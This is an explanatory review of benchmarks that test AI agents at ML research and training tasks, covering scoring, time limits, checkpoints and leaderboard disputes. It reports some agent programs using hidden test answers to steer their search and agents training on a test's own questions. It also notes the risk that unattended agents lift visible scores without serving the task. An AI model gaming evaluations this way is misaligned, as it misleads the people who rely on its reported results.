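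The reference is also easier to beat than it may appear. OLMo 2's recipe comes from a much longer training run. In its 12-hour version, the step size falls to zero only over the last 0.42 billion tokens, a little over 1% of training, while Opus 5.5 let it fall over the last 40%. A human expert who had spent a few days tuning a recipe for a 12-hour run might well have done better than 14.17. Opus 5.5's result shows that an agent can produce a training plan that suits a new budget better than a published recipe does, but not that the agent beats the best human effort at the same task.

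The gains on the two language-modeling tasks can't be compared directly because their metrics use different scales. *Singularity-Bench* divides the reference's perplexity by the agent's, which gives Opus 5.5 a score of 1.11, or 11% better than the reference. Training programs usually report the logarithm of perplexity, and on that scale the improvement is only 4%. The Shakespeare task's metric, bits per character, is also logarithmic.

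### What different time limits test

Opus 5.5 started its main training run after 44 minutes, by which time the Shakespeare task would have been over. With 12 hours, an agent has time to repair the software, measure how many tokens per second each model size allows and plan the rest of the session around one long run. Planning and caution matter a lot because the agent can't repeat that run if it goes wrong. A crash can also leave the agent without a saved model, as happened in *Singularity-Bench* when one agent's garbled command ended its session after 53 minutes.

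A 40-minute limit rewards different abilities. In the Shakespeare task, agents trained models on about 900,000 characters, few enough for a network to start memorizing them. They launched between six and thirteen scripts per run. They had to remember a suitable recipe, choose a model small enough to finish training in time, and keep it from overfitting. They had little time to invent new methods or speed up training on the hardware.

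1GC-7RC was partly modeled on Autoresearch, an open-source project that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in 2026. Autoresearch has a shorter limit of five minutes per experiment but lets the agent run experiments all night. The agent edits a single training script for a small language model, runs it and keeps the change if the model's predictions on validation text improve. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the script has about 630 lines and describes hundreds of such experiments run without human supervision. In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), agents may change the architecture, the optimizer, the model size and almost everything else in that script, but not the data or the scoring code.

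Because every run lasts five minutes, very different changes can be compared. For example, a larger network that learns more from each example but processes fewer of them is judged by its result after the same five minutes. However, the winning design is the best only for that GPU and time limit, and a larger model might win on a faster chip.

*AutoScientists* (2026) shows what kinds of changes such a short limit favors. Its team of agents found seven changes that improved the model. Some fitted more training steps into the five minutes, some gave the model more weights to use on each token, and some made each training step more effective. The first kind increases training speed, so its value depends on the hardware. An idea that helps only after hours of training would fail this test.

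Running hundreds of experiments against the same validation text brings back the problem of lucky picks, on a larger scale than in 1GC-7RC. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* adds the more serious concern that an agent working unattended may improve the visible score in ways that miss the purpose of the task. The usual precaution is to score the final result once on held-out text.

### Starting from a strong record

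In Autoresearch and 1GC-7RC, the agent starts from a modest script. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024, is a much harder starting point. Contestants train a language model with 124 million weights from scratch on eight H100 GPUs, trying to reach a fixed prediction error as quickly as possible. Each new record builds on the code of the last. In April 2026, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors, who had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

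Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned this history into 19 tasks. In each one, the agent gets the code of one record and tries to match the speed of the next. The score is the fraction of the human speedup that it recovers:

FSR = (t_old − t_agent) / (t_old − t_new)

If the old record takes 10 minutes, the next one takes 8 and the agent reaches 9.5, the agent has recovered a quarter of the improvement. Agents could also receive hints about what the human contestants had changed, in the form of pseudocode, a description or a short paper. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% on average. With all three types of hint, the best agent, built on OpenAI's o3-mini, recovered about 46%.

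In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues had the o3-mini agent build on its own earlier work instead of the human records. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup but only 20% of the second, compared with 60% of the second when it started from the human code. By the third step it recovered nothing. When each task started from fresh human code, the results didn't show how quickly the agent's own errors accumulated.

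Those results come from models of early 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. By April 2026, the official list included four records credited jointly to an AI agent and a person. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents ran about 10,000 experiments in two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. One, using Opus 4.7, reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human baseline.

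The largest test so far is Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, with 153 runs by 18 models. The agents had no internet access and started from a tuned script that needs 3,290 steps. The best human claim was 2,600. Anthropic's Fable 5 got down to 3,010 steps in 24 hours, closing 41% of the gap to the human claim, and to 2,726 in just under nine days, closing 82%.

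The time limit also changed the order of the agents. After 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro led with 3,100 steps to Kimi K3's 3,125. After about three and a half days, Kimi K3 was ahead, with 2,930 steps to 3,058. The early lead may have been chance, because two runs of the same agent typically differ by 54 steps after a day. The later gap is much larger, but Prime Intellect continued only the most promising run of each model, so it can't say how often that gap would recur.

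The choice of starting record also determines what kind of idea an agent needs. METR classified all 77 human and AI records by where their main idea came from. Most of the first 20 applied known techniques, and only one, the Muon optimizer, was an invention. A third of the later records were inventions. A task that starts from an early record therefore mainly tests whether the agent knows the literature, while one that starts from a late record tests whether it can find an improvement after many skilled people have already looked for one.

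Agents do less well on that second kind of test. In July, METR (2026) started six agents from the 78th record, which takes about 86 seconds. Two agents with older models produced gains that vanished when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real but modest improvements. METR estimates very roughly that human work costs $2,500 for each 1% of speedup. By that measure, agents were better value than human work only up to about $3,000 of spending at most. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of its 153 runs. The winning agents combined known ideas and tested them more carefully than the others did.

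A small gain is more impressive over a strong baseline, but it is also harder to measure. Prime Intellect requires eight training runs for every claimed record because a single run can reach the target by luck. Gains over a weak baseline are large enough to see without repeated runs, but they don't show whether an agent is competent or outstanding.

### Tasks too large for random weights

From-scratch tasks have to be small enough for an agent to train a useful model within the time limit, which restricts what a designer can test. Kampa and colleagues already had to make an exception for segmentation at 80 minutes. Longer limits allow larger tasks but are expensive. One agent's pass through all six tasks of *Singularity-Bench* takes about 350 GPU-hours, and the benchmark's results table has one submission per agent and task. A designer with a fixed budget has to choose between long runs,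 which resemble real research more closely, and enough repeats to rank the agents.

Small tasks can also reward methods that fail on large models. METR warns that training 124 million weights probably differs a lot from training more than 100 billion. Some methods do also work on large models. For example, the developers of the much larger Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted Muon, which came out of the speedrun. A benchmark that scores only small models can't show which methods will work on large ones.

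The rule also applies to tasks without a fixed dataset. In *Connect Four AlphaZero from Scratch*, agents have three hours on consumer hardware to build a program that learns Connect Four by playing against itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did with chess and Go. The first player can always win with perfect play, so the test is whether the program wins when it moves first against a solver that makes no mistakes. Opus 4.7's programs won in seven of eight trials, and no other agent's programs won in more than two. In January 2026, no leading agent could complete the task reliably, but a few months later it was nearly too easy, and other small tasks with a well-known solution can become too easy just as quickly.

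Some skills can't be taught from random weights within any budget that a benchmark could provide. Following instructions, writing software and answering hard scientific questions all require a model that already has a good command of language. In *Singularity-Bench*, even agents that started from the pretrained Llama-3.2-1B produced models that did no better than guessing on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A model trained from random weights in 12 hours would show no measurable ability on those questions, so the pre-training task scores perplexity instead.

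## Setting tasks that allow any pretrained checkpoint

An agent can fine-tune a model in hours even if it took weeks to pretrain, so a designer who allows checkpoints can set much larger tasks than one who requires training from scratch. The score then also depends on which checkpoints exist, which ones the agent can access, and how well it chooses among them. All three affect MLE-bench results.

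### How MLE-bench awards medals

Chan and colleagues started from 5,673 finished Kaggle competitions. They dropped those that Kaggle classes as community competitions, screened the remaining 586 by hand and kept 75. They graded each by how long an experienced engineer would need today to produce a sensible solution, not counting training time. The 22 "low" competitions take under two hours, the 38 "medium" ones two to ten hours, and the 15 "high" ones longer. The "low" competitions also form MLE-bench Lite, a version that is cheaper to run.

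Kaggle often keeps test answers secret after a competition ends. In those cases, Chan and colleagues set aside part of the public training data, usually 10%, as a new test set. The medal thresholds on the human leaderboard depend on the number of teams. In a competition with 1,500 teams, the top 150 earn at least bronze, the top 75 at least silver and the top 13 gold. In a competition with 80 teams, the top 40% earn a medal.

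The main result is the medal rate, the percentage of attempts that win a medal of any color. Chan and colleagues meant it to be demanding, and note that only nine people have ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions.

Human contestants often had weeks or months, while the agents get 24 hours. Kaggle also often lets people submit up to five times a day and see a score on part of the test data, while the agents see no score. Both differences favor the humans, but the agents' largest advantage is that they compete years later.

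### A weights rule that nobody wrote down

Besides requiring a separate model for the predictions, MLE-bench's rules forbid looking up other people's solutions. Otherwise Chan and colleagues leave the method open.

In their code repository, Chan and colleagues recommend at least three runs per competition but call the standard time limit and hardware "not a strict requirement". *Agents*, the repository's guide to running agents, covers how to isolate the agent from the host computer and how to check that it can't read the test labels. Neither document mentions pretrained weights or network access. The original paper encourages developers to report whether their agent had internet access but sets no rule.

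In practice, then, an agent may use any checkpoint that its developer's setup lets it reach, and it can be hard for outsiders to establish which ones those are. The startup Dalpha entered an agent in March 2026 and described its workspace as having "no network access". In the repository's GitHub discussion *Add DALPHA MLE-Bench Results*, BenMyoung then mentioned that the agent downloads pretrained weights during the run. When another user pointed out the contradiction, BenMyoung explained that the phrase had meant no web search. Dalpha's *Cobra Agent* now says that the agent performs no web search but may download weights.

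Agents may also be able to load checkpoints that the original contestants were not allowed to use. The agents' task description comes from the Overview and Data tabs of the competition's Kaggle page, but Kaggle usually puts restrictions on outside data and models under a separate Rules tab.

A designer who wants to let agents use any pretrained checkpoint should say so explicitly and give every agent the same access to checkpoints, for example through a local copy of a model library with no other network access. The designer should also record the date of that copy, because an agent tested a year later could otherwise choose from more and better checkpoints.

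### Newer checkpoints against older competitors

Chan and colleagues concede that agents often use newer technology than the people they are ranked against, and that this may make older competitions easier. They partly account for this by rating difficulty from the viewpoint of an engineer today, but the medal thresholds are still based on the original contestants' results.

The technological gap can be large, as in a 2013 competition on recognizing birds from sound recordings, one of the 22 in the Lite set. *MLExpert* describes a run in which the agent began with hand-designed audio features and LightGBM, a program that builds decision trees. It then switched to features from PANNs, a family of pretrained audio networks, and finally fine-tuned AST, a pretrained audio transformer. Its AUROC rose from 0.58, barely better than guessing, to 0.964. PANNs appeared in 2019 and AST in 2021, so nobody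 in the original competition could have used either.

The checkpoints don't account for the whole rise. The agent also changed the classifier on top of AST, adjusted the training schedule and averaged several saved versions of the model. An earlier version of the same agent started from a similar score, 0.60, and reached only 0.88. An agent still has to find a good approach and carry it out well, but it has options that the people it is ranked against didn't have.

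It can be much harder to tell whether a newer checkpoint made the difference. In AI4Code, a 2022 competition, contestants received Python notebooks with the explanatory text cells out of order and had to work out where each one belonged among the code. The score is Kendall's tau, which measures how well two orderings agree and is 1 for a perfect match. Another user, pjwb-hue, looked up the results in the discussion of Dalpha's entry. The bronze threshold is 0.853, and the best of the other agents' attempts had reached 0.836. Dalpha's three runs scored between 0.855 and 0.861.

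BenMyoung said the final model was DeBERTa-v3-large, the same checkpoint the winning human team had used. But the training code Dalpha later published for AI4Code fine-tunes ModernBERT-large, which was released in December 2024, about two years after the competition. BenMyoung explained that the models varied between runs and that the published code came from one of the three runs. No one in the discussion established which model earned which score.

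What the medal shows depends on which checkpoint the agent used. If it used DeBERTa, it passed the threshold with weights that the human contestants could also have downloaded. If it used ModernBERT, some of its lead could come from two years of progress in text models. The lead over the threshold is only 0.002 to 0.008, so a better checkpoint could account for all of it. A slightly easier test could too, since MLE-bench scores this task on 20,000 notebooks taken from the original training data. The published code also closely follows the winning team's design, which the agent's language model may have seen in training.

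A designer could remove the mismatch by allowing only checkpoints that existed when the competition closed. That would make the comparison with humans fairer, but the task would no longer show how useful an agent is for work done today, which is the main advantage of allowing any checkpoint. A 2013 bird classifier built without pretrained audio networks is of little use now. Using recent competitions keeps the mismatch small for a while, but the designer has to keep replacing them.

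An easier remedy is to publish the competition's date and the agent's starting checkpoint for each medal. Readers could then separate medals won with checkpoints that existed when the competition ran from medals won with later ones.

### The 2024 hardware test

If agents won medals by training large models, they should win fewer without a GPU. Chan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with GPT-4o running in AIDE, a program built for Kaggle tasks that drafts many solutions and branches out from earlier ones. The agent won medals in 9.1% of competitions with no GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two. The standard errors are 1.0, 0.5 and 2.0 points, so the three results are indistinguishable. Chan and colleagues also read logs from the two-GPU runs and found no attempt to use the second GPU.

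The test shows that this agent's medals did not depend on heavy training. A medal rate of 8.7% amounts to six or seven of the 75 competitions, and some competitions, such as those on tabular data, need little computing power. The test is much weaker evidence about pretrained weights, because Chan and colleagues did not report which submissions used them, and an agent without a GPU can still train a classifier on a checkpoint's frozen features.

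Training may still be important in MLE-bench, because GPT-4o may have been too weak an engineer to benefit from better hardware. Chan and colleagues found that all three agent programs they tested planned poorly around time and computing limits. For example, the programs ran commands that overloaded the machine's memory or disk, and they rarely accounted for how long their code would run. GPT-4o's medal rate rose only from 8.7% to 11.8% when it had 100 hours instead of 24.

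Current agents win medals in competitions where GPT-4o could not. On AI4Code, they fine-tune large text models on well over 100,000 notebooks, which would be impractical without a GPU. Repeating the experiment with a 2026 agent would probably show a clear effect.

### Searching the web for a model

A language model tends to suggest the methods that were common in its training data. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *MLE-STAR*, saw this when agents proposed logistic regression, a simple statistical method, for a competition on detecting toxic comments. Pretrained text models are the usual choice for such a task. They built an agent that looks for models on the web before it writes any code:

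1. The agent searches Google for four effective, recent models for the task and collects example code for each, since it may not know how to use them.
2. It writes a training script for each model and measures the results on validation data.
3. It starts from the best script and adds the others one at a time, averaging their predictions, until the validation score stops improving.

The agent refines its solution only after that. It switches off or alters parts of the script to find the one that affects the score most, tries several versions of that part, and moves on to another. At the end, it combines two solutions it developed in parallel.

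Nam and colleagues compared MLE-STAR with AIDE by running both agents three times on each of the 22 Lite competitions, using Gemini 2.0 Flash as the language model for both.

| Agent | Valid submission | Above human median | Gold | Any medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 78.8% | 39.4% | 12.1% | 25.8% |
| MLE-STAR, one solution | 95.5% | 57.6% | 25.8% | 37.9% |
| MLE-STAR, plain average of two solutions | 95.5% | 60.6% | 25.8% | 43.9% |
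| MLE-STAR, complete | 95.5% | 63.6% | 30.3% | 43.9% |

The paper also reports a larger gain, from 25.8% to 63.6%, but the second number comes from MLE-STAR with a stronger language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. With the same language model, the gain is 18 percentage points.

Some of those points come from MLE-STAR's greater reliability. AIDE produced no valid submission in about a fifth of its attempts, and MLE-STAR in fewer than one in twenty. Among valid submissions, AIDE won medals in about 33% and the single-solution MLE-STAR in about 40%. The web search and the more focused refinement together account for the remaining seven points, but Nam and colleagues did not test the search separately.

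The two agents' choices of model are more direct evidence. In image classification, AIDE mostly used ResNet, a network design from 2015, while MLE-STAR mostly used EfficientNet and the Vision Transformer, which are four to five years newer. MLE-STAR won medals in 37% of its attempts at these competitions and AIDE in 26%. Nam and colleagues credit the newer models, which is plausible, but the Lite set has only about nine image classification tasks. With three attempts at each, the difference is about three medals.

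The search can also miss recent models. EfficientNet and the Vision Transformer were no longer new in 2025, and the search did not find RealMLP, a recent network for tabular data. After a person supplied a description and example code, the agent added RealMLP to its solution without further help. The same web search could also return a winning solution, which the rules forbid the agent to read.

According to BenMyoung, Dalpha's agent instead compared several pretrained text models for AI4Code, including CodeBERT, DeBERTa and ModernBERT, by running experiments of a few minutes each on a small part of the data. It then fully trained only the best combination. This takes less compute than fully fine-tuning every candidate, but it can pick the wrong model if one that learns quickly from little data falls behind when it gets more.

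According to pjwb-hue, another agent, MARS, had tried CodeBERT and other pretrained text models on AI4Code in more than twelve rounds without reaching the bronze threshold. BenMyoung attributes Dalpha's better result to how its agent recovers when progress stalls, for example by handing the problem to a fresh agent. No experiment separates the effect of this recovery from the effect of the choice of checkpoint, and the score in a free-choice task measures skill at both.

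### From 17% to 79%

The best agent in October 2024, AIDE with OpenAI's o1-preview, won medals in about 17% of attempts. The table shows how that rate has risen since then. The last row is the result Dalpha reported, and the other rows come from the public leaderboard that Chan and colleagues keep in the repository.

| Date | Agent and language model | Hours | Low | Medium | High | All 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
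| Oct 2024 | AIDE, o1-preview | 24 | 35.9% | 8.5% | 11.7% | 17.1% |
| May 2025 | AIRA-dojo, o3 | 24 | 55.0% | 22.0% | 21.7% | 31.6% |
| Sep 2025 | InternAgent, DeepSeek-R1 | 12 | 62.1% | 26.3% | 24.4% | 36.4% |
| Nov 2025 | Thesis, GPT-5-Codex | 24 | 65.2% | 45.6% | 31.1% | 48.4% |
| Dec 2025 | ML-Master 2.0, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 24 | 75.8% | 50.9% | 42.2% | 56.4% |
| Feb 2026 | MLEvolve, Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 12 | 80.3% | 57.9% | 42.2% | 61.3% |
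| Mar 2026 | Cobra Agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash Previews | 24 | 86.4% | 81.6% | 62.2% | 79.1% |

The medium competitions account for most of the rise. AIDE won medals in fewer than one in eleven attempts at them, while Dalpha's agent won medals in more than four in five.

Better language models explain only part of this. A program called R&D-Agent scored 22.4% with o1-preview, while AIDE had scored 17.1% with the same model. Newer checkpoints may also have contributed. The human leaderboards are fixed snapshots from 2024, but the supply of checkpoints keeps growing, so an agent could gain medals without becoming a better engineer. The agents' leaderboard doesn't list starting weights, so it is impossible to say how many medals were gained that way.

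Some medals are also weak evidence of skill. Chan and colleagues list four competitions in which files available to the agent leak the test answers or information that makes a near-perfect score trivial. In three others, the top human score is so close to the median that a tiny difference can decide the medal. They have postponed the corrections to a second version of the benchmark to avoid invalidating earlier results.

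In the latest results, from October 2026, *MLExpert* tested several language models on the Lite set under its 12-hour limit. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 did best. Each won medals in 17 of the 22 competitions (77.3%) in one of the two programs it ran in, and one medal fewer in the other. A much smaller model, with 35 billion weights, went from 37.9% to 72.7% after post-training on coding, scientific and Kaggle-style tasks that excluded the benchmark's own competitions.

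These scores are lower than the 86.4% that Dalpha's agent achieved on the same 22 competitions seven months earlier with older language models. Dalpha's agent had twice as long per competition and ran in a program built for this kind of work. The difference is only two medals, which is too small to show a decline.

Even the list of competitions can vary. In *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)*, warlockee (2026) reported medals in 20 of 22 competitions from a single run of an agent called Orze. One of the 20 was a gold in Spaceship Titanic, which is not among the 22 competitions that Chan and colleagues list. The entry leaves out a listed competition on New York taxi fares, in which Orze got no medal, a result warlockee blames on a fault in the grading program. On the official list, Orze has 19 medals, or 86.4%, the same as Dalpha's agent.

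### The dispute over the leaderboard

hundredwz (2026), in *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)*, submitted a score of 62.7% to the leaderboard for an agent that improves its solutions over many generations. Another user, AtrixTang, read the published code and objected in February 2026 that the program graded every attempt against the hidden test answers and used the score to decide which attempts to develop further. AtrixTang argued that such an agent is fitting its solutions to the test answers, and that its results belong on a separate leaderboard.

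MLE-bench's own data suggest how much this kind of feedback could be worth. Chan and colleagues calculated how often an agent wins at least one medal in *k* attempts at a competition, when it has made *n* attempts in all and *c* of them won medals:

pass@k = average over competitions of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* attempts out of *n*, so the fraction is the chance that none of the picked attempts won a medal. For AIDE with o1-preview, the medal rate was 16.9% with one attempt and 34.1% with eight. An agent that can see its test scores could therefore submit the best of eight attempts and roughly double its medal rate without building better models. An agent that also uses the scores to guide its next attempts could gain more.

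A second user, JunnHuo, pointed out that nobody can check for such feedback when a team keeps its code private, and asked for columns showing whether the code is open and whether the agent avoids test feedback. Joe Needham, who maintains the repository, replied that source code and full methodology are not mandatory, but that the leaderboard shows whether the code is available. Needham accepted the entry on February 20. The maintainers later marked LoongFlow and another agent, Disarray, which had scored 77.8%, as using leaked test labels, then moved both to a separate table.

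The separate table dealt with test feedback, but participants complained that the remaining agents still differed in hardware, time limits and outside help. The default GPU, an A10, has 24 gigabytes of memory. hundredwz used two A10s or two H20s, warlockee an H100 with 80 gigabytes, and Dalpha an A100 with 80 gigabytes alongside a consumer graphics card. Time limits on the leaderboard range from 12 to 36 hours. Some agents search the web for models during the run, and others start with a prepared list of recommended ones.

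More time alone can raise an agent's medal rate substantially. The agent PiEvolve appears twice on the leaderboard with the same main language model, and it has a medal rate of 52.0% after 12 hours and 61.3% after 24. This nine-point difference is larger than the gaps between most neighboring entries. It is also much larger than GPT-4o's gain in 2024 from four times as many hours, which suggests that better agents make better use of extra time.

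A prepared list of models changes what the score measures, because it moves the choice of checkpoint from the agent to its developer. If the list already says that a certain audio network works well for bird sounds, the agent's medal is evidence that it can fine-tune that network, but not that it can find one. An agent that searches the web during the run still makes that choice itself. Both kinds of help are legitimate in a product, but a benchmark meant to measure how well agents choose checkpoints should forbid prepared lists or rank the agents that use them separately.

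Dalpha's entry made the question of openness pressing. Its score of 79.1% would have put it at the top, and another user, snl3576, objected that outsiders could not tell how the agent had achieved it. Dalpha responded by publishing code from five competitions, which revealed the confusion over DeBERTa and ModernBERT. On April 24 the maintainers paused new submissions while they worked on new criteria. An entry that warlockee filed in May includes a signed-off disclosure that the agent's software passes on no signals from the hidden test set, but the disclosure has no line for the checkpoints that the agent used.

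## Giving every agent the same checkpoint

When every agent starts from the same weights, their scores are easy to compare, but it is harder to tell how much each agent achieved. The supplied model can already do part of the task, and a designer who doesn't measure that initial ability will credit the agent with it.

### Ten hours to post-train a small model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can turn a base model into one that does a particular job well. It supplies four base models: Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B from Alibaba, SmolLM3-3B from Hugging Face and Gemma-3-4B from Google. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of weights. The benchmark pairs each model with each of seven tests, which makes 28 runs per agent.

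In each run, the agent has ten hours on one H100 GPU and unrestricted internet access. It gets no starter code, training data or suggested settings. It may use any training method and any data except the test's questions and answers, but it may not change the scoring script or fine-tune any model other than the supplied one. It may run the scoring script on the target test during the session, so it can keep a version that scored well by luck, as it can on four of the 1GC-7RC tasks.

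Rank and colleagues reproduce parts of a run in which Opus 4.5 trained Gemma-3-4B to write Python functions. The untouched model solved none of the 20 problems the agent tried first. The agent searched the web for programming exercises, wrote a filter to remove any that appear in the test, and started training on 203,178 examples. The command timed out almost six hours later, with training 38% complete. With less than four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples. It then found that the trained model wouldn't load because a configuration file was missing, fetched the file, and measured a score of 28.7%. A last round with 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%.

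That run's method was typical. Every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate worked examples. Only agents built on Claude models tried reinforcement learning, always after a first round of fine-tuning. Opus 4.6 wrote three to eight or more versions of its training script per task, mostly to change the data, formatting or settings. Many agents also stopped early. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex usually finished within two or three hours.

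### From 7.5 to 23.2

The table shows the average over the four base models on each test, in percent. The best agent is Opus 4.6. The official models are the instruction-following versions that the developers released.

| Test | Untouched base models | Base models with examples in the prompt | Best agent | Official models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition math) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
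| GSM8K (school math) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| BFCL (function calling) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The weight of test *i* in the average is proportional to

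w_i = 1 / (official_i − untouched_i)

so a test counts for more when the official models improved less on it. As a result, raising any one test from the untouched level to the official level adds the same amount to the average, about 6.2 points.

Opus 4.6 raised the average by 15.7 points. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt raised it by 10.6 points, about two-thirds as much, without changing any weights. Rank and colleagues explain that base models often fail because they answer in the wrong format. The harness uses a chat layout and requires answers in a fixed form, so a model that finds the right number but writes it in the wrong place gets no credit.

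On the science test, a model can raise its score just by learning the answer format. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score 25%, but the untouched models score 8.5%. A model that learned only to answer every question with one of the four letters would gain 16.5 points. That would add 3.7 points to the weighted average, almost a quarter of the best agent's total improvement.

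Rank and colleagues also dropped the chat layout when they added examples to the prompt, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the examples. On the school math test, the normal scoring already includes ten examples, so the layout probably explains most of the jump from 20.4% to 45.0%. Still, both changes affect only how the question is presented and don't teach the model any math.

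The exception is function calling, where the model has to turn a request into a correctly written command for another program, with exactly the right values. Prompt examples barely help on this test, while Opus 4.6's training raises the score from 1.5% to 75.9%. In the weighted average, this test alone puts Opus 4.6 ahead of prompt examples by 5.5 points. Its overall lead is only 5.1 points, so on the other six tests combined, the models it trains score slightly below untrained models that see examples.

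The score of 23.2 is therefore good evidence that the agent can find suitable data, set up fine-tuning and produce a model that answers in the required form, but weak evidence that it can make a model better at math or science. The two-thirds figure only compares the sizes of two gains and doesn't show what made up the agent's gain. Training may have added some ability on one test and damaged some on another. Any post-training team also has to teach the format, since users don't want to paste examples into every question.

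For this reason, Rank and colleagues expect raising the score from 7.5 to around 30 to be relatively easy. They think getting close to the official models will take learning from stronger models, reinforcement learning or new methods. The score covers 28 different runs, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, writes in its summary *PostTrainBench* that it reflects "broad post-training competence". But each trained model takes only one test, and at the level agents had reached in March 2026, one kind of test determined whether they scored above or below the prompt examples.

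Most agents at that time could not do even the easy part. Only five of 22 combinations of language model and agent program scored above 18.1, and three scored no better than the untouched models. But scores rose quickly, from 9.9 for Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, to 17.1 for Opus 4.5, released two months later. As agents improve, they will exhaust the gains from format, and the benchmark will start to measure harder skills.

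### Beating the official model at one skill

An agent built on GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, while Google's official version scores 67%. An agent also trained SmolLM3-3B to score 91% on the same test, compared with 84% for the official version, which Hugging Face had trained to use tools. Rank and colleagues list a third win on the science test, where the agent-trained Gemma-3-4B scored 33% and the official version 31%, but chance could easily produce a two-point difference on 448 questions.

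An agent with ten hours can beat a team with thousands of GPU-hours because the two have different goals. Google needed one model that can chat, reason, write code, work in many languages and behave safely. The agent needed a model that writes correct function calls, and it could spend all its time and data on that. Function calling also suits a short project because the answers follow a strict pattern and a program can check them immediately. The 89% doesn't measure how well the model still does other tasks.

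This result is also a best case. The same agent averaged 30.8% across all its function-calling runs, partly because it trained three of the four base models on the test's own questions, and such runs are assigned the untouched model's score. The result shows that an agent can beat an official model on a narrow target, but not that it does so reliably.

### Controls for a shared round of training

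The prompt examples make PostTrainBench's score easier to interpret because they show what a much simpler step achieves. *Singularity-Bench* goes further in its task on mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training. Agents without internet access use a supplied data collection to prepare Llama-3.2-1B for a later round of training, which is the same for every agent and consists of five hours of reinforcement learning on 43,000 math, coding and science problems. The score is the average accuracy on three tests, and the agent doesn't know which tests they are.

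| Preparation before the shared reinforcement learning | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.095 |
| Equal shares of all 15 supplied datasets | 0.117 |
| PRISM, a published human mixture | 0.175 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol's | 0.178 |
| Opus 5's | 0.201 |
| Opus 5.5's | 0.319 |

The first three rows are controls. With no preparation, the score comes entirely from Meta's pretraining and the shared reinforcement learning. That score, 0.095, overstates what the model can do. The model gets 0.283 on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test where guessing gives 0.25, so its accuracy on the math and programming tests must be almost zero. The second control uses as much text and the same training setup as the human mixture, but involves no judgment about the data. It adds only 0.022 to the score, which could be due to chance. The human mixture adds 0.080, and Opus 5.5's adds 0.224.

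These controls change how the weaker results look. Kimi K3, running in OpenAI's agent program Codex, scored 0.118, which is only as good as mixing the datasets in equal shares, a method that takes no skill. *Singularity-Bench* divides each result by the human one, which turns this score into 0.67 and suggests that the agent did two-thirds as well as the human recipe. Three other agents made the model worse by training it, but without a control, their scores of 0.039 to 0.051 could look like small achievements.

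Answer format was decisive here too. The shared reinforcement learning makes very small changes to the weights and mostly teaches models to answer in the form the checker accepts. Models that could already answer in that form, including the best three, gained little or no reward during that stage. The task is meant to measure how well an agent prepares a model to learn from reinforcement learning, but the result depends largely on how well the model answers before that stage begins.

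Opus 5.5 trained the model almost entirely on worked solutions with full reasoning. It gave every example the same framing as the later training and ended each one with an answer in the graded form. When its own checks showed that the model was writing complete programs where the grader required functions, it added exercises that ask for functions. More than half the tokens in the human mixture were raw web text and code. Opus 5.5 used fewer tokens than the human mixture, 13.2 billion compared with 14.8 billion, so more training doesn't explain its win.

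Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol instead removed the reasoning and trained on short final answers. This kept answers within the length limit but held accuracy on the math test to about 0.1, compared with Opus 5.5's 0.286. The weakest agents copied long reasoning without teaching the model to finish it. One of their models hit the length limit on 78% of its math answers, and an unfinished answer scores zero. Every agent started from the same weights, so these differences reflect the agents' choices, although each agent ran only once.

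### When the supplied model is already good

In the reinforcement learning task, *Singularity-Bench* gives agents a much more capable checkpoint to train, GLM-4.7-Flash from the Chinese company Z.ai. This model has about 30 billion weights and can already fix some software bugs. The agent gets 655 practice tasks and must build the training system itself. The score averages the share of problems solved on two sets: 73 tasks like the practice ones and 100 real bugs from the public benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

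The untrained model scores 0.384. A published human recipe raises the score to 0.539. Opus 5.5 raises it to 0.533, GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.530 and Opus 5 to 0.517. None of the three agents' scores differs measurably from the human recipe's. Opus 5.5's model and the human-trained model each solved 18 problems that the other missed.

The high starting point makes weak agents look better than they are. GLM 5.3 in Codex reached 0.399, which is 74% of the human recipe's score. But it improved the model by only 0.015, about a tenth of the human recipe's gain of 0.155 and well within the range of chance variation. Seven of the eight agents built on open-weight models made no measurable improvement, and the eighth lowered the score to 0.182.

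Most of those failures were engineering faults, which a table of scores alone would not show. Several agents submitted a model after one to four updates, while the human recipe made 108. In one case, the export program left out some of the trained weights. Another agent repeatedly saved its model in BF16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits, and its updates were so small that rounding erased almost all of each one.

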